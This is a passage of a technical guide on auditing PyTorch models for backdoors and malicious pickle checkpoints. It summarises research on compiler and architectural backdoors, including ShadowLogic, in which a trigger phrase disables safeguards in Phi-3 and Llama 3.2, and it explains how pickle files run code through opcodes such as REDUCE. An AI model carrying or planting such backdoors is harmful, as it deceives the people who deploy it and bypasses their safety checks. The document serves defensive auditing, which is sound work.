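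*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to seven language models, which chose between two answers in tasks such as medical decisions. With Inductor, triggered inputs produced the attacker's answer 85.1% of the time on average. Retraining the later layers on a small trusted dataset cut this to 2% or less. Retraining worked less well in Chen and colleagues' tests, where one image model still gave the attacker's answer 24% of the time, compared with 10% for a clean model. A company that retrains a suspicious model should therefore test it afterwards.

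Most differences between compiled and uncompiled models probably have nothing to do with attackers. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 116 bugs in `torch.compile` that gave wrong results without an error message. Such bugs made up 57 of the 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports they collected from one year. In one case, a model that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on successive calls returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because PyTorch reused outdated compiled code.

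An accidental bug usually depends on a particular operation or an unusual setting, and the auditor can often reproduce it in a few lines of code. A backdoor is more likely to depend on a pattern unrelated to the task and to push the model towards one particular answer, although these differences aren't conclusive.

### The model graph

Tampering can also be hidden in the model's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier with an added path that led from the original image to a late layer and reacted to a small checkerboard. In a ten-class test, accuracy was 80.2% on clean images and 10.0%, the same as guessing, on images with the checkerboard.

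Retraining a model from scratch removes a backdoor in its weights, but this one survived because it was in the code that defines the model. When the researchers retrained a model on photos of celebrities, the checkerboard made it identify everyone as Will Smith. However, the attacker could not choose in advance which wrong answer the model would give.

According to Bober-Irizar and colleagues, the backdoor's path from input to output must contain no trainable parameters, or training might cancel the backdoor. The auditor can look for such a path in the graph that torch.fx produces. Ordinary models also have shortcuts between layers, but a path that starts at the raw input and bypasses everything trainable needs an explanation.

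*ShadowLogic* applies the same idea to the language models Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. A phrase at the start of a prompt switches off the model's safeguards, with a success rate above 60%. HiddenLayer, the security company that developed the technique, warns that the backdoor survives conversion to another format, so converting a suspicious model does not clean it.

A backdoor in the graph can steal data without opening a network connection. Servers often process requests from several users together, as a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) shows how a backdoored model can copy data from one user's request into another user's answer, which the server then sends as usual. The paper also presents a checker that traces which inputs can affect each output. It can prove that a model keeps the requests separate, but the proof covers only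 this type of attack.

### Telling rounding from tampering

Differential testing means giving the same inputs to two implementations and comparing the results. This code compares a PyTorch classifier with its compiled version, assuming that `model` and a batch of `images` already exist:

```python
model.eval()
compiled = torch.compile(model)
with torch.no_grad():
    a, b = model(images), compiled(images)

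difference = (a - b).abs().amax(dim=1)
changed = a.argmax(dim=1) != b.argmax(dim=1)
print(difference, changed)
```

The first line turns off dropout, which would otherwise make the results differ at random. For each image, the code prints the largest change in any score and whether the predicted class changed. Here are invented results for three images, with the score for "cat" before the score for "dog":

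| Image | Uncompiled scores | Compiled scores | Largest change | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.314158, 1.072211 | 2.314157, 1.072213 | 0.000002 | Cat both times |
| B | 1.500001, 1.500000 | 1.500000, 1.500002 | 0.000002 | Cat, then dog |
| C | 2.105330, 1.118204 | 0.914020, 3.650377 | 2.532173 | Cat, then dog |

Image A shows normal rounding. If rounding moves each score by at most 0.000002, it can change the predicted class only when the top two scores are within 0.000004 of each other. In image A they are 1.24 apart. In image B they are 0.000001 apart, so rounding could explain the new class. Image C needs investigation because its scores changed about a million times more than rounding would explain. It would need investigation even if the predicted class had stayed the same.

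Chen and colleagues found differences of about a millionth or less when they ran 100 ordinary images through each of several models. Language models often use less precise numbers, which makes normal differences much larger. The auditor should therefore measure the normal range on the same type of model and at the same precision before choosing a limit.

Near-ties like image B are easy to find. Chen and colleagues searched for them in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, and in 31 they found patterns that reliably changed the prediction after compilation. They had no evidence that anyone had tampered with these models. An attacker might still be able to use such a pattern, but its presence doesn't show that the model's maker was malicious.

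For a result like image C, the auditor can rerun the test with a clean copy of the compiler. If the discrepancy disappears, the installed compiler is the likely cause. If it remains, the auditor can compare the compiled and uncompiled versions of the model layer by layer. In the language models that Wang and colleagues altered, the two versions' results stayed almost identical through the early and middle layers, then diverged sharply near the layer that contained the backdoor.

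Comparing a model's outputs with and without compilation can't reveal a backdoor that is present in both versions. If malicious loss code has trained a backdoor into the weights, both versions will misbehave, and so will a copy in another framework. The auditor has to check the loss values during training to find this kind of backdoor. If the backdoor is in the graph, the auditor can rebuild the model from its published description, load the same weights and compare the outputs of the two models. The rebuilt model will lack the hidden path, so the outputs will differ on inputs that contain the trigger.

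### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

All these comparisons need an input that contains the trigger. If each random test input has probability p of containing it, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Trigger | p | Number of tests | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| Invented example | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.7% |
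| ImpNet's text trigger | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 million | 81% |
| ImpNet's image trigger | About 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰ | Any practical number | Almost 100% |

If each test has probability p of containing the trigger, an auditor needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of hitting it. For ImpNet's text trigger, p is 1 in 4.8 million, so the auditor needs more than 14 million tests. Even this is optimistic, because p is calculated from the number of ways to space seven "and"s up to nine words or word fragments apart, which assumes that every test passage has "and"s in roughly the right places. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the trigger and found no matches.

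The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs an attacker would use. If the trigger is a strange pattern of pixels and all the tests are ordinary photos, p is practically zero, and adding more photos won't help.

Even a test that includes the trigger may not reveal the backdoor. If one film review in 2,000 mentions Ed Wood, a test on 5,000 reviews has a 92% chance of including at least one that does. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model without the backdoor misjudged almost 9% of reviews. At that rate, it would misjudge about 430 of the 5,000, and two or three more mistakes would not stand out.

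### Reviewing the arithmetic

Random tests are unlikely to set off a rare trigger, so the auditor also has to read the code that does the arithmetic. Comparing the new version with an older, trusted one limits the reading to changes in the loss, the optimizer and the operators (functions such as addition or convolution), including their C++ and CUDA code.

Loss code normally needs the model's predictions and the correct answers. If it alters the inputs, invents new labels or runs the model a second time, the auditor should ask why. Some legitimate training methods do these things, for example to help a model handle distorted images, but their documentation should mention it.

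An optimizer needs the parameters, the gradients (which show how changing each parameter would affect the loss) and a few settings. It normally doesn't need to read the training images. The auditor can check simple cases by hand. For example, in plain gradient descent, a parameter of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.1 should become 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.48.

In operator code, a condition that checks for a particular pattern of values is suspicious, but special cases are often legitimate. Li and colleagues describe a bug that made the compiled version of the function `polygamma` less accurate. PyTorch's developers fixed it by adding a special case for when one of the function's settings is 1. They had a mathematical reason, and the auditor should look for one behind every special case. If there is none, the condition may suggest a trigger to test, which works far better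 than choosing inputs at random.

People are not very good at this kind of review. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14 people compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. Before they knew about the backdoors, 8 preferred the backdoored code for one model and 10 preferred it for the other. After a warning about a possible backdoor, only one person found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found the one in the other. Several people flagged harmless code instead. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an auditor should not rely on reading alone, and should use a tool to list every path through the model graph and compare the list with one from a trusted version.

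## How pickle rebuilds objects and runs code

A PyTorch checkpoint can also contain malicious code. Most checkpoints are pickle files, and loading one runs the instructions in it. The Python documentation's *pickle* page therefore warns: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

Harmless pickles also contain instructions, and most of these files call functions, so the auditor has to find out which functions each one calls and with what arguments.

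### A machine with a stack

Python's pickle module contains a simple interpreter, often called the pickle machine, which reads a file's opcodes (instructions) one at a time. It keeps objects in a stack and a memo. Most opcodes add objects to the top of the stack or remove them from it. The memo is a numbered list where the machine can store an object and fetch it later, for example when the same object appears twice in a list. When the machine reaches the opcode `STOP`, it returns the object on top of the stack.

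To build the dictionary `{3: 4}`, for instance, the machine pushes an empty dictionary onto the stack, then 3, then 4. The opcode `SETITEM` removes the two numbers and adds them to the dictionary as a key and a value.

The machine can do very little by itself. According to comments in the source code of Python's `pickletools` module, it has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it runs each opcode once, from first to last. This makes a pickle easier to follow than most Python scripts. However, the machine has built-in opcodes only for common types such as numbers, strings and lists. To rebuild anything else, it has to import a class or function from a Python module and call it. Python functions don't have the machine's limits, so one call to `exec` can run a whole program.

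A pickle stores functions and classes by name only. Their code stays in a module, which must be installed on the computer that loads the file. According to the Python documentation, this is deliberate, so that developers can fix a bug in a class and still load old files. The same file may therefore behave differently with another version of a library.

Pickle stores functions by name, which hardly limits attackers. They can't add a new function to the file this way, but every copy of Python comes with functions that run shell commands or Python code. The file can pass the payload to one of them as an ordinary string.

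### Opcodes that import, invoke and alter

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a scanner for pickle files, sorts the opcodes that matter for security into three groups. The table shows the main opcodes.

| Group | Opcode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Import | `GLOBAL` | Imports a global (a function, class or other object) whose module and name follow the opcode |
| Import | `STACK_GLOBAL` | Does the same with a module and name from the stack |
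| Import | `EXT1`, `EXT2`, `EXT4` | Looks up a number in a registry and imports the global listed there |
| Invoke | `REDUCE` | Calls a function or class with a tuple of arguments |
| Invoke | `NEWOBJ` | Creates an object through its class's `__new__` method |
| Invoke | `BUILD` | Restores an object's saved state, through its `__setstate__` method if it has one |
| Alter | `SETITEM`, `SETITEMS` | Adds entries to a dictionary |
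| Alter | `APPEND`, `APPENDS` | Adds items to a list |

An import can be dangerous even if the file never calls what it imports, because importing a module runs its code, as Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* pointed out in 2021. That is harmless for `collections`, which comes with Python. If the module is unfamiliar, the auditor has to read it too.

The `EXT` opcodes were meant to make pickles shorter. Developers would agree on numbers for popular classes and list them in a registry in Python's `copyreg` module. The number alone doesn't identify the global, so the auditor needs to know what was in the registry when the opcode ran. Qin and colleagues found that a pickle can change the registry while it loads, which can hide the global it will import. An ordinary model file has little reason to use these opcodes, so the auditor should ask for an explanation if one appears.

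`BUILD` can run code without a visible function call. In an example from the Python documentation, a class called `TextReader` reads a text file line by line. An open file can't be pickled, so the pickle stores only the file's name and the current line number. When a program loads the pickle, `BUILD` calls the class's `__setstate__` method, which reopens the file and skips to the right line.

So opening a file while loading a pickle can be legitimate. But whoever writes the pickle also chooses the file name, and `TextReader` would also open a file of passwords. To judge a `BUILD`, the auditor has to read the `__setstate__` method in the installed library and then check the data that the pickle passes to it.

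The `SETITEM` opcode is usually harmless. In the source code of Python's pickle module, it runs `dict[key] = value` on whatever object is below the key and value on the stack, without checking that the object is a dictionary or that the pickle created it. A pickle could therefore import a table of settings that the running program uses and change an entry. Normal pickles fill in objects they have just built, so one that imports an existing object and then writes to it needs a closer look.

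### How `__reduce__` chooses the function

When Python saves an object of a type it has no opcodes for, it usually calls the object's `__reduce__` method, which the class can define to control how the object is rebuilt. The method returns a function and a tuple of arguments, and Python writes both into the file. On loading, the pickle machine calls the function with those arguments and uses the result as the rebuilt object.

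*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a made-up library with a `Tensor` class that works this way. The class's `__reduce__` method returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name. The pickle contains only these two names. When someone loads it, the function opens the file and reads the weights.

`__reduce__` can also return the object's state and any list or dictionary items. Python writes the state with `BUILD`, list items with `APPEND` or `APPENDS`, and dictionary items with `SETITEM` or `SETITEMS`. Most of the opcodes in the table above therefore appear in ordinary files because of what a class's `__reduce__` method returns.

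The `__reduce__` method runs only on the computer that saves the object, and its code is not stored in the file. The loader does not check whether the function named in the file has anything to do with the object it is supposed to rebuild, so an attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` method returns any function that the victim's computer can import. An attacker can also write the opcodes by hand, without a class.

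### Two pickles side by side

The script below writes two short pickles. The first rebuilds an `OrderedDict`, a dictionary that keeps its entries in order, which PyTorch uses for model weights. The second calls `print` as a harmless stand-in for a command.

```python
import pickle, pickletools
from collections import OrderedDict

class Saved:
    def __init__(self, function, argument):
        self.function = function
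        self.argument = argument

    def __reduce__(self):
        return self.function, (self.argument,)

def write(name, function, argument):
    data = pickle.dumps(Saved(function, argument), protocol=3)
    with open(name, "wb") as file:
        file.write(pickletools.optimize(data))

write("dict.pkl", OrderedDict, {"bias": 0})
write("print.pkl", print, {"hello": 0})
```

The script prints nothing, because saving a function does not call it. `optimize` removes opcodes that store objects in the memo if no later opcode retrieves them. The class `Saved` does not appear in either file.

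The table shows the stack after each opcode, with the top of the stack on the right.

| Opcode | Stack for `dict.pkl` | Stack for `print.pkl` |
|---|---|---|
| `PROTO` | Empty | Empty |
| `GLOBAL` | `OrderedDict` | `print` |
| `EMPTY_DICT` | `OrderedDict`, `{}` | `print`, `{}` |
| `BINUNICODE` | `OrderedDict`, `{}`, `'bias'` | `print`, `{}`, `'hello'` |
| `BININT1` | `OrderedDict`, `{}`, `'bias'`, `0` | `print`, `{}`, `'hello'`, `0` |
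| `SETITEM` | `OrderedDict`, `{'bias': 0}` | `print`, `{'hello': 0}` |
| `TUPLE1` | `OrderedDict`, `({'bias': 0},)` | `print`, `({'hello': 0},)` |
| `REDUCE` | The finished `OrderedDict` | `None` |
| `STOP` | Empty; the loader returns the `OrderedDict` | Empty; the loader returns `None` |

`PROTO` gives the version of the pickle format, and `TUPLE1` wraps the dictionary in a tuple because `REDUCE` needs its arguments in that form. At `REDUCE`, the first file creates an `OrderedDict` with one entry. The second prints `{'hello': 0}` on the screen, and the result is `None` because `print` returns nothing. (A dictionary is an odd thing to print, but it lets the two files match opcode for opcode.)

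Both files use the same nine opcodes in the same order and differ only in the global and one string. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs commands, and replace the dictionary with a command. The Python documentation has an example of such a pickle, which imports `os.system` and uses it to run the harmless command `echo hello world`.

A scanner that flagged every `REDUCE` would flag both of these files and many harmless models. Checking the global works much better here, because rebuilding a model's weights never requires `print`.

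An auditor can't always judge a pickle file by the globals it imports. Qin and colleagues note that some benign YOLO models, which detect objects in images, import `getattr`, a function that fetches a named attribute of an object. When Python uses one of the older pickle formats to save a class defined inside another class, it writes a call to `getattr`. The call is routine when its argument is the name of an inner class, but `getattr` can also fetch a function that runs commands. The auditor has to read the arguments and see what the file does with the result.

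Real `OrderedDict` pickles look slightly different from `dict.pkl`. Python normally calls `OrderedDict` with an empty argument tuple and then adds the entries, so `EMPTY_TUPLE` and `REDUCE` come before `SETITEM` or `SETITEMS`.

### Reading a pickle without loading it

Python comes with a module called `pickletools`, which lists the opcodes in a file without carrying them out. The command `python -m pickletools print.pkl` gives this result:

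```
    0: \x80 PROTO      3
    2: c    GLOBAL     'builtins print'
   18: }    EMPTY_DICT
   19: X    BINUNICODE 'hello'
   29: K    BININT1    0
   31: s    SETITEM
   32: \x85 TUPLE1
   33: R    REDUCE
   34: .    STOP
highest protocol among opcodes = 2
```

The number on the left is the opcode's position in the file, and the next column shows the opcode's byte. The option `-a` adds a short explanation to each line. An auditor can start at the import at position 2, follow the stack to `REDUCE` at position 33, and work out that the file calls `print` with a dictionary.

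A very similar command, `python -m pickle print.pkl`, would call `print`, because it loads the file to display the object in it. For this reason, the Python documentation's *pickletools* page recommends `pickletools` for files from an untrusted source.

Calling `pickle.load` to see what is in a file is unsafe because a payload runs at `REDUCE`, before `pickle.load` returns anything. Checking the type of the result is therefore too late, and the result may look normal anyway. Trail of Bits inserted a call that printed "Hello World!" into a pickled list. Loading the file printed the message and then returned the original list. A model file with a payload could likewise load as a model that works perfectly.

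Pickle's virtual machine runs each opcode as it reads it, so catching errors doesn't make loading safer. If a file is damaged near the end, a payload near the beginning will already have run by the time Python raises the error. An auditor who wants to watch what a suspicious pickle does when loaded should read it first, then load it only on a disposable machine.

The listing for a large model can run to thousands of lines. This script prints only the imports:

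```python
import pickletools, sys

IMPORTS = ("GLOBAL", "STACK_GLOBAL", "INST", "EXT1", "EXT2", "EXT4")

with open(sys.argv[1], "rb") as file:
    for opcode, argument, position in pickletools.genops(file):
        if opcode.name in IMPORTS:
            print(position, opcode.name, argument)
```

For `print.pkl`, the output is `2 GLOBAL builtins print`. (`INST` is an old opcode that imports a class and creates an object from it in one step.) The auditor can then look up each position in the full listing to find the arguments.

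Files in newer formats take more work. Since Python 3.8, the default pickle format has been version 4 or 5, and both import globals with `STACK_GLOBAL`. The script prints `None` beside that opcode because the names are on the stack. In the full listing, the names are usually the last two strings before the opcode, but they may instead come from the memo, and the auditor then has to find where they were stored. In versions 0 to 2, Python usually writes the module `builtins` under its old name, `__builtin__`, so a search for one name can miss the other.

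`pickletools` also stops at the first `STOP`, although a file can contain several pickles in a row and a program may load them all. Comparing the position of `STOP` with the size of the file shows whether more data follows. In `print.pkl`, `STOP` is at position 34 and the file is 35 bytes long, so nothing follows it. PyTorch normally puts its pickle inside an archive, and the auditor has to extract it before using `pickletools`.

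An error from `pickletools` does not mean that a file is harmless, because the module makes some checks that the loader doesn't. For example, it reports an error if objects are left on the stack after `STOP`, whereas the loader ignores them and returns its result as usual.

Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, translates a pickle into roughly equivalent Python without running the pickle. Some people may find the Python easier to read than a list of opcodes. For the list with the added message, Fickling produced one line that called `eval` on the `print` statement and another that created the list.

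### How common pickle still is

Python once tried to check whether a pickle was safe to load. Its developers removed those checks in Python 2.3, released in 2003. A comment in Python's source code explains that nobody had analyzed the format well enough to guarantee its safety, and that no use of pickle justified the effort.

People now routinely download models from strangers, a use those developers did not have. Kellas and colleagues found that Hugging Face repositories containing pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of those came from repositories that also offered the model in safetensors, a safer format that stores only weights, so the total isn't a count of pickle downloads. Repositories that offered only pickle accounted for more than 400 million.

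The Python documentation suggests signing pickles to detect tampering, or using a simpler format such as JSON. A signature can't show that a stranger's model was harmless to begin with, though. Moving to a format without instructions deals with the problem more directly, and many developers have done so. Two studies of Hugging Face give very different figures for how many still use pickle:

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
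|---|---|---|
| Repositories studied | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| When created | Any time up to March 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Monthly downloads | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| How they identified pickle | File extensions | Hugging Face's scan results, and further checks where there were none |
| Share containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The age of the repositories probably explains most of the difference. Kellas and colleagues counted every popular repository, including those created before Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. They also counted repositories that added a safetensors copy but kept the old pickle file. Qin and colleagues looked only at repositories created in the year to June 2026, when developers could choose a safer format from the start.

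Counting by file extension can overstate the use of pickle, because a file with a typical pickle extension may contain something else. The effect seems small, since Qin and colleagues ruled out 580 (about 6%) of the 10,125 files whose extensions suggested pickle.

People still download older models, so the 9.3% figure does not show that pickle has nearly disappeared. If all the repositories in the first study were still popular in mid-2026, about 32% of those and the 10,023 newer ones combined would contain pickle. This estimate is rough because some older repositories will have lost their users or deleted their pickle files, and neither study covers repositories created between April and June 2025.

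Attackers also prefer pickle. Kellas and colleagues say that almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use it, with payloads that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control of the computer. But an auditor who rejected every pickle file would also reject models from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI. All three companies have models among the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues counted, and the most popular one, with 7.2 million downloads a month, came from OpenAI.

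## What an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint contains

It is easier to spot an odd checkpoint after taking a normal one apart. These two lines save a tensor with two rows and three columns:

```python
import torch
torch.save(torch.tensor([[1., 2., 3.], [4., 5., 6.]]), "tensor.pt")
```

### The archive

Since version 1.6, `torch.save` has written an uncompressed ZIP archive. PyTorch's documentation lists these entries:

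| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| `data.pkl` | A pickle of the saved object, without the tensors' numbers |
| `byteorder` | The word "little" or "big", for the order in which the computer stores the bytes of a number (since version 2.1) |
| `data/0`, `data/1` and so on | The numbers, in blocks called storages |
| `version` | A version number |

In `tensor.pt`, the pickle takes up about 150 bytes and `data/0` takes up 24. The entries are in a folder named after the file, so the pickle's full name is `tensor/data.pkl`. Recent versions of PyTorch also write a few tiny undocumented entries, such as `.format_version` and `.storage_alignment`. Their names start with a dot, like those of hidden files, but they contain only short strings.

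Other harmless oddities come from how PyTorch writes the archive. It puts filler between entries so that each entry's data starts at a multiple of 64 bytes. A developer can also turn off the checksums that ZIP programs use to detect damage. Unzipping the file may then fail or produce a corruption warning, but `torch.load` still reads it.

Checkpoints from before version 1.6 have a different format, which `torch.load` still accepts and `torch.save` can write on request. The file contains five pickles followed by the raw numbers. The first pickle contains only a fixed "magic number" that identifies the format, the next two describe the format and the computer, the fourth contains the saved object, and the fifth lists the storages. Running `pickletools` on such a file shows only the magic number, because it stops after the first pickle. To see the rest, the auditor can open the file in Python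 and call `pickletools.dis` on it five times, since each call continues where the last one stopped.

The magic number offers no protection against malicious code. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization*, the loader has to unpickle the first item before comparing it with the expected number. If a user passed the earlier example `print.pkl` to `torch.load` with the restricted mode off, Python would call `print` before PyTorch reported "Invalid magic number; corrupt file?" A user who sees that error may think that nothing ran.

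An old checkpoint of a whole model may also contain the Python source of the model's classes, which looks like hidden code. PyTorch compares this saved source with the installed source and shows a warning if they differ, but it doesn't run the saved source.

### How PyTorch rebuilds the tensor

This is the disassembly of `data.pkl` from `tensor.pt`, without the positions and the opcodes that store objects in the memo:

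```
PROTO        2
GLOBAL       'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'
MARK
MARK
BINUNICODE   'storage'
GLOBAL       'torch FloatStorage'
BINUNICODE   '0'
BINUNICODE   'cpu'
BININT1      6
TUPLE
BINPERSID
BININT1      0
BININT1      2
BININT1      3
TUPLE2
BININT1      3
BININT1      1
TUPLE2
NEWFALSE
GLOBAL       'collections OrderedDict'
EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
TUPLE
REDUCE
STOP
```

The pickle first imports `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, the function that rebuilds the tensor. Each `MARK` shows where a tuple begins. `BINPERSID` uses the inner tuple, `('storage', FloatStorage, '0', 'cpu', 6)`, as a persistent identifier.

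A persistent identifier refers to an object outside the pickle. The pickle format doesn't define what the identifier means, so the program that loads the file must supply a function to look up the object. PyTorch's function accepts only identifiers that begin with "storage". Here it reads six 32-bit numbers (24 bytes) from the archive entry `data/0`. It looks only inside the archive, so the identifier can't make PyTorch open another file on the disk.

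The word `cpu` records where the tensor was when the user saved it. A tensor saved from a GPU has a label such as `cuda:0`, and PyTorch tries to load it onto that GPU unless the user specifies another device.

The last `REDUCE` calls `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with six arguments. PyTorch's *Source code for torch._utils* gives their names:

| Argument | Value in `tensor.pt` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `storage` | The storage from `data/0` | Where the numbers are |
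| `storage_offset` | 0 | The tensor starts at the first number |
| `size` | (2, 3) | Two rows and three columns |
| `stride` | (3, 1) | The next row is three numbers further on, and the next column is one |
| `requires_grad` | False | PyTorch need not compute gradients for this tensor |
| `backward_hooks` | An empty `OrderedDict` | No extra functions to call during training |

If rows and columns are counted from zero, the number in row r and column c is at position 0 + 3r + c of the storage. The number in row 1, column 2 is therefore at position 5, where the storage contains 6.0.

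Two tensors can share a storage. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, one tensor contains the numbers 1 to 9 and another contains 2, 4, 6 and 8. The archive has a single storage with the nine numbers, and the second tensor selects its four using an offset of 1, a size of (4) and a stride of (2).

Tensors can share storage, and PyTorch saves the whole storage even if a saved tensor uses only part of it. This can make a file much larger than its tensors. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, saving the first five values of a 999-value tensor puts all 999 in the file. Hundreds of numbers that no tensor uses may therefore come from a careless save. They can't run by themselves, but they could be private data that the author didn't mean to publish.

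The `backward_hooks` argument is worth a quick check in every tensor. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls when it computes gradients, so a hook in a checkpoint could run code long after loading. PyTorch no longer saves hooks and keeps the argument only so that old files still load. In a recent checkpoint, the argument should be an empty `OrderedDict`, and any other value needs an explanation.

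### State dicts, whole models and training checkpoints

PyTorch recommends saving a model's state dict, a dictionary that maps each parameter's name to a tensor. The state dict also includes buffers, which are values such as running averages that the model keeps but the optimizer doesn't adjust.

The documentation's example is a small model called `MyModule` with two linear layers. Its state dict has four entries: `l0.weight` with eight numbers, `l0.bias` with two, `l1.weight` with two and `l1.bias` with one. At four bytes per number, the storages should be 32, 8, 8 and 4 bytes long.

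The pickle of this state dict refers to three globals: `collections.OrderedDict`, `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` and `torch.FloatStorage`. The pickle of a model with hundreds of layers may contain only these three, since pickle imports each global once and then fetches it from the memo. Number types other than 32-bit floats add other storage names, such as `torch.LongStorage` for integers. The pickle normally also contains a `BUILD` opcode, which attaches the layers' version numbers to the dictionary.

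If the user saves the model itself with `torch.save(model, ...)`, the pickle has to name the class of every layer. For `MyModule`, it adds four globals:

- `__main__.MyModule`
- `torch.nn.modules.linear.Linear`
- `torch._utils._rebuild_parameter`
- `__builtin__.set`

`set` only creates a collection of distinct items, though it may look alarming because it is in the same module as `eval` and `exec`. PyTorch's layers use a set for some of their settings. `__main__.MyModule` is more of a problem because its code is in the author's Python script. The user needs that script to load the model, and the auditor has to read it too.

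A checkpoint saved for resuming training is typically a dictionary with the model's state dict, the optimizer's state dict and the number of passes through the data so far. The optimizer's state consists mainly of tensors, numbers and lists, so it usually adds no unfamiliar globals, but it can make the file much larger. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for each parameter and a step counter for each tensor, so a training checkpoint about three times as large as the weights alone is normal. For `MyModule`, which has 13 parameters in four tensors, Adam's state would add 26 numbers and four counters.

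NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, often adds unfamiliar names. For example, if a training script saves its best test score as a NumPy number, that number adds `numpy.core.multiarray.scalar`, `numpy.dtype` and `_codecs.encode` to the pickle. (With NumPy 2, the first name begins with `numpy._core`.) `torch.save` uses version 2 of the pickle format, which has no opcode for raw bytes, so Python writes the bytes as text and uses `_codecs.encode` to convert them back on loading. An auditor could think from the function's name that it unscrambles hidden text.

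Unfamiliar names are common in popular models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model referenced a global that PyTorch's restricted mode doesn't allow by default. Many of these globals came from NumPy or Hugging Face's Transformers library. There were only 36 different ones, so an auditor who looks up each name once and keeps notes will soon recognize most of them. The auditor still has to check the arguments each time.

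### Inspecting a checkpoint without loading it

An auditor can examine a checkpoint in five steps without running anything from it:

1. List the archive. The entries should match those described above, and each name should appear once, because ZIP programs may disagree about which of two identical names to read.
2. Check the sizes. Each storage should be as long as its persistent identifier implies.
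3. Disassemble `data.pkl` with `pickletools`.
4. List the globals.
5. Look up each unfamiliar global in the source code of the library it comes from.

This script lists the entries with their sizes, then extracts the pickle:

```python
import sys, zipfile

with zipfile.ZipFile(sys.argv[1]) as archive:
    for entry in archive.infolist():
        print(entry.file_size, entry.filename)
    name = next(n for n in archive.namelist() if n.endswith("/data.pkl"))
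    with open("data.pkl", "wb") as file:
        file.write(archive.read(name))
```

The auditor can then run `pickletools` and the earlier import-listing script on the extracted `data.pkl`. If extraction fails because the checkpoint isn't a ZIP archive, it may be in the older format. An entry called `constants.pkl` means the file is a TorchScript archive, a different kind of model file that contains program code.

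The size check works the same way on large models. *03 LOADING TORCH MODEL DETAILS* traces the loading of a Llama language model. The identifier for its first tensor refers to storage 0 and gives a length of 525,336,576 numbers. Each 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so `data/0` should be 1,050,673,152 bytes long. If the entry were much longer, the auditor would want to know what the extra bytes were.

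Some checkpoints have no `data` folder because PyTorch saves tensors from certain devices, such as those that use the XLA compiler, as NumPy arrays inside the pickle. A very large `data.pkl` with NumPy globals may come from one of these checkpoints.

A long disassembly is tedious to read, and PyTorch comes with a viewer that can help:

```
python -m torch.utils.show_pickle "tensor.pt@*/data.pkl"
```

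According to its PyTorch source code, the viewer replaces every class or function named in the pickle with a stand-in object, so it never imports or calls the real ones. For `tensor.pt`, it prints a single call to `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with its arguments. However, in version 2.6 the stand-ins can't accept dictionary entries, so the viewer stops with an error when it tries to fill the `OrderedDict` of an ordinary state dict. Trail of Bits' Fickling is a better choice for state dicts. It can read the extracted `data.pkl`, and according to its PyPI page, its `--trace` option follows the pickle's operations without carrying them out.

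PyTorch's documentation suggests another way to see the tensors' shapes: calling `torch.load` under `FakeTensorMode`. This saves memory because PyTorch doesn't load the tensors' values, but it still unpickles `data.pkl`, so an auditor shouldn't use this method before reading the pickle.

The last of the five steps takes the most time. As with any pickle, the auditor should read the code that each global can run and check what the file passes to it. It is best to download the library and read it as text, without importing it. The auditor should also check the spelling of the package name, since an attacker could publish a package whose name differs from a well-known one by a letter.

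### PyTorch's own list of unfamiliar globals

PyTorch can do part of this work with a function called `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`:

```python
from torch.serialization import get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint
print(get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("training.pt"))
```

The function reads `data.pkl` without running it, collects the globals it references, and removes those that the restricted mode permits. For a plain state dict, it returns an empty list. For the training checkpoint with the NumPy score, the list contains `numpy.core.multiarray.scalar` and `numpy.dtype`, but not `_codecs.encode`, which PyTorch permits by default. "Unsafe" is misleading here because it means only that a global is not on the permitted list. The result can include both harmless NumPy functions and functions that run shell commands, without distinguishing between them.

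The documentation warns that the function misses types that the pickle creates while it runs. For example, when a file names `numpy.dtype` and passes it a short code for the kind of number, NumPy returns an object of a more specific class, such as `numpy.dtypes.Float32DType`. That class name appears nowhere in the file, so a user can permit every global on the function's list and still get an error about an unlisted class. The list therefore gives an auditor the names in the file, but not everything that calls to them might produce.

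The function also leaves out any globals that the user or a library has already added to the permitted list, so its result depends on what the program has done beforehand. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a function that adds classes from Megatron Core, a library for training large models, to this list. After a program calls it, PyTorch no longer reports those classes. The auditor should therefore run the check in a new Python process that has imported only PyTorch.

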